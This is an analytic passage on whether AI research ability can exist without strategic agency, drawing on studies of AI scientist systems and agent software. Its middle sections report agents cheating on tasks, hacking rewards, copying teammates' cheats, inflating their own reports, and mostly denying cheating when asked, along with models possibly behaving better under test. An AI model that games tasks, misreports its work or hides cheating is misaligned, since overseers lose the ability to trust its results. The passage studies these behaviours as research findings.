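DENDRAL and a language model have almost nothing in common, so the assumption that both started with the same basic layout fails here. Comparing them supports the claim that research reasoning can exist without strategic agency, but only for a narrow part of research, because DENDRAL's makers had already framed the problem and decided what could count as a hypothesis. The comparison is not evidence about whether a single system capable of both research reasoning and strategic agency would use separate mechanisms for them.

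Theorem provers don't supply the missing evidence. When a language model writes a proof in Lean, the checker rejects every invalid step, so the model cannot carry on as if the step had worked. In the chemistry task, the agent could ignore a color change in the record. A model can therefore be very good at mathematics and still handle experimental evidence badly.

Differences in training could explain the agents' profile without any separate mechanisms. Scientists seldom describe the hypotheses they dropped, so their papers leave out much of how they change their minds. McClelland and Lupyan similarly hid verb endings from their network. Rewarding correct final answers would make this worse, because an agent that remembers the right answer from its training text earns the full reward even if it ignores the data it is given.

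Ríos-García and colleagues recommend training models directly on the quality of their reasoning. This could also help test whether research reasoning can exist without strategic agency. Developers could take two copies of one model, reward the first only for correct answers and the second for responding properly to evidence as well, and then test both copies for persistence and deception. If the second copy became a better scientist without scheming more, this would be better evidence that the two abilities can be separate than any patient can give. If it became better at both science and scheming, Yudkowsky's argument that they require the same skills would look stronger.

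### Inventing a method

Ordinary research tasks may be too easy to show what a system can do. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) describes The AI Scientist, which comes up with ideas, runs experiments and writes papers. One of its papers passed the first round of review at a workshop, but the workshop accepts 70 per cent of submissions. People who have already worked on a problem are stricter judges. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) covers CRUX, a Princeton project in which agents wrote papers on researchers' own questions. The researchers graded the papers and rejected them.

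*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a still harder task, set by the research group Epoch AI. Agents had to invent a way of training AI models that would match a recent human method they had never seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol did best, achieving 15 per cent of the human method's improvement, while Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent.

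GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that took Luna through its later training, could carry out a long engineering project from a vague request but fell far short when the project required a new idea. Scientist AI needs nearly the reverse. This evidence also comes from only one invention, and human researchers who tried to match it might have failed too.

The agents' reports made their results sound better than they were. This might be deception, but the chemistry agents' behavior suggests a more ordinary explanation, since an agent that doesn't take in its own results will also describe them inaccurately. To tell the two apart, researchers could look for signs in the agent's working that it recognized the failure before writing the report.

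### How often models cheat

Epoch's test mostly measures capacity, whereas a cheating rate measures propensity. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan, reports how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 per cent. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the seven lowest rates in the same ranking, with Claude Fable 5.2 at 4.1 per cent, and that Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 62.8 per cent.

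The strongest models are among those that cheat least, which is evidence against the idea that being good at research makes a model cheat. A LessWrong post, *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, provides some evidence for the idea. It found that Claude Fable 5 led both in speeding up the training of an image classifier and in exploiting loopholes in the task. Both results are compatible with the view that cheating depends more on how developers train a model than on how capable it is.

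A model with a low rate of cheating can still be likely to cheat during a long project. Suppose a project offers 100 chances to cheat and a model takes each with a probability of 0.8 per cent. It then has about a 55 per cent chance of cheating at least once, or 98 per cent if the probability is 4.1 per cent per chance. These figures assume that the chances are independent. If a model cheats only in one or two unusual situations, most projects will involve no cheating. A model that can tell when it is being tested might also behave better in tests than at work.

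Cheating isn't necessarily deception either, because an agent may exploit a loophole openly. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports behavior closer to deception. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked.

Propensities can also change quickly. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, far more subjects than any study of patients could include. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so most of the time after seeing a teammate cheat. When the record showed that the cheat had been accepted, 94 per cent copied it. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 per cent cheated. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated later on a new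 problem with no examples in front of them, compared with 32 per cent of those that had seen an empty record.

These agents had the same abilities as before, and only what they had just read was different. The same concern applies to the Parkinson's patients, whose honesty may have depended on how much they wanted the reward. If a research system is honest only because nothing has yet prompted it to cheat, its strategic agency is still intact.

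### Whether the software is part of the mind

All the agents in these studies depend on software around the model. This software stores what has happened, decides when to stop, and sends the model's requests to the right tools. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* compares this arrangement to Descartes's division between mind and body, although here the split separates functions that a human brain keeps together, such as memory and the choice of actions. If the software does the planning, it is not obvious whether the model counts as having strategic agency.

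Studies disagree about how much the software matters. In the analysis by Ríos-García and colleagues, the choice of software accounted for 1.5 per cent of the explained variation in success, and the model's reasoning ability for 41.4 per cent. Yet MINT Research reports that changing the software raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC, a puzzle benchmark, from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. The original software had deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, and eventually its older actions too, which left the model somewhat like K.C.

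These findings are compatible. Both kinds of software in the first study kept a running history, so neither left the model with the equivalent of amnesia. Because access to a history hardly varied, it would explain little of the variation in results, however important it was.

Software can supply parts of research reasoning as well as memory. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) describes an agent built to plan, which spent 83 per cent of its steps on tests and none on explicitly updating its beliefs. When a protocol made the agent link every change of belief to a piece of evidence, it went through the whole cycle from hypothesis to revised belief. Without the protocol, the agent may still have revised some beliefs, but its planning did not lead it to record the changes.

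In other systems the software divides the work into roles. ARIA's *Can an AI scientist really discover knowledge* describes one called Albert. One role proposes hypotheses, a Director chooses which to test and when to stop, and a Technician carries out the experiment and is instructed not to invent the research plan. A Chronicler condenses old records when they get too long. On its own, the Technician does laboratory work competently but doesn't set the aims of the research, while Albert as a whole chooses its own experiments over a long investigation.

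Some philosophers hold that a notebook can be part of a person's mind if the person relies on it the way others rely on memory. By that standard, there is a strong case that the Chronicler's summaries are part of Albert's mind. But the answer needn't be the same for everything the software does. A line of code such as "continue until the tests pass" contains a goal that an engineer wrote and anyone can read. A plan that the model wrote yesterday and the software saved is still the model's plan. If the Director is a language model, its judgment about what to test next comes from the model, not from the software that prompts it.

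Safety depends on the combination, because that is what acts. Finding no strategic agency in the Technician tells us little about Albert. Drawing the boundary tightly around the model also makes the existence claim too easy to satisfy, since any model that waits for a prompt would count as a researcher without agency, however well it planned when asked.

A model that developers have rewarded for finishing long tasks may have learned to plan, and it could then still plan without the software around it. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* points out that the same software can surround models trained in different ways. Looking at how the parts connect is therefore not enough to tell where the planning happens.

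Researchers could test whether a model does its own planning by giving it an open scientific problem and connecting it to software that stores its notes, runs the experiments it chooses and otherwise sends only the prompt "go on". Nobody gave the professor this test. If the model still chose good experiments, it would be doing the planning itself. If it stalled until a Director told it what to try, the planning would depend on the Director. Researchers could then change the Director's instructions and run the same model again.
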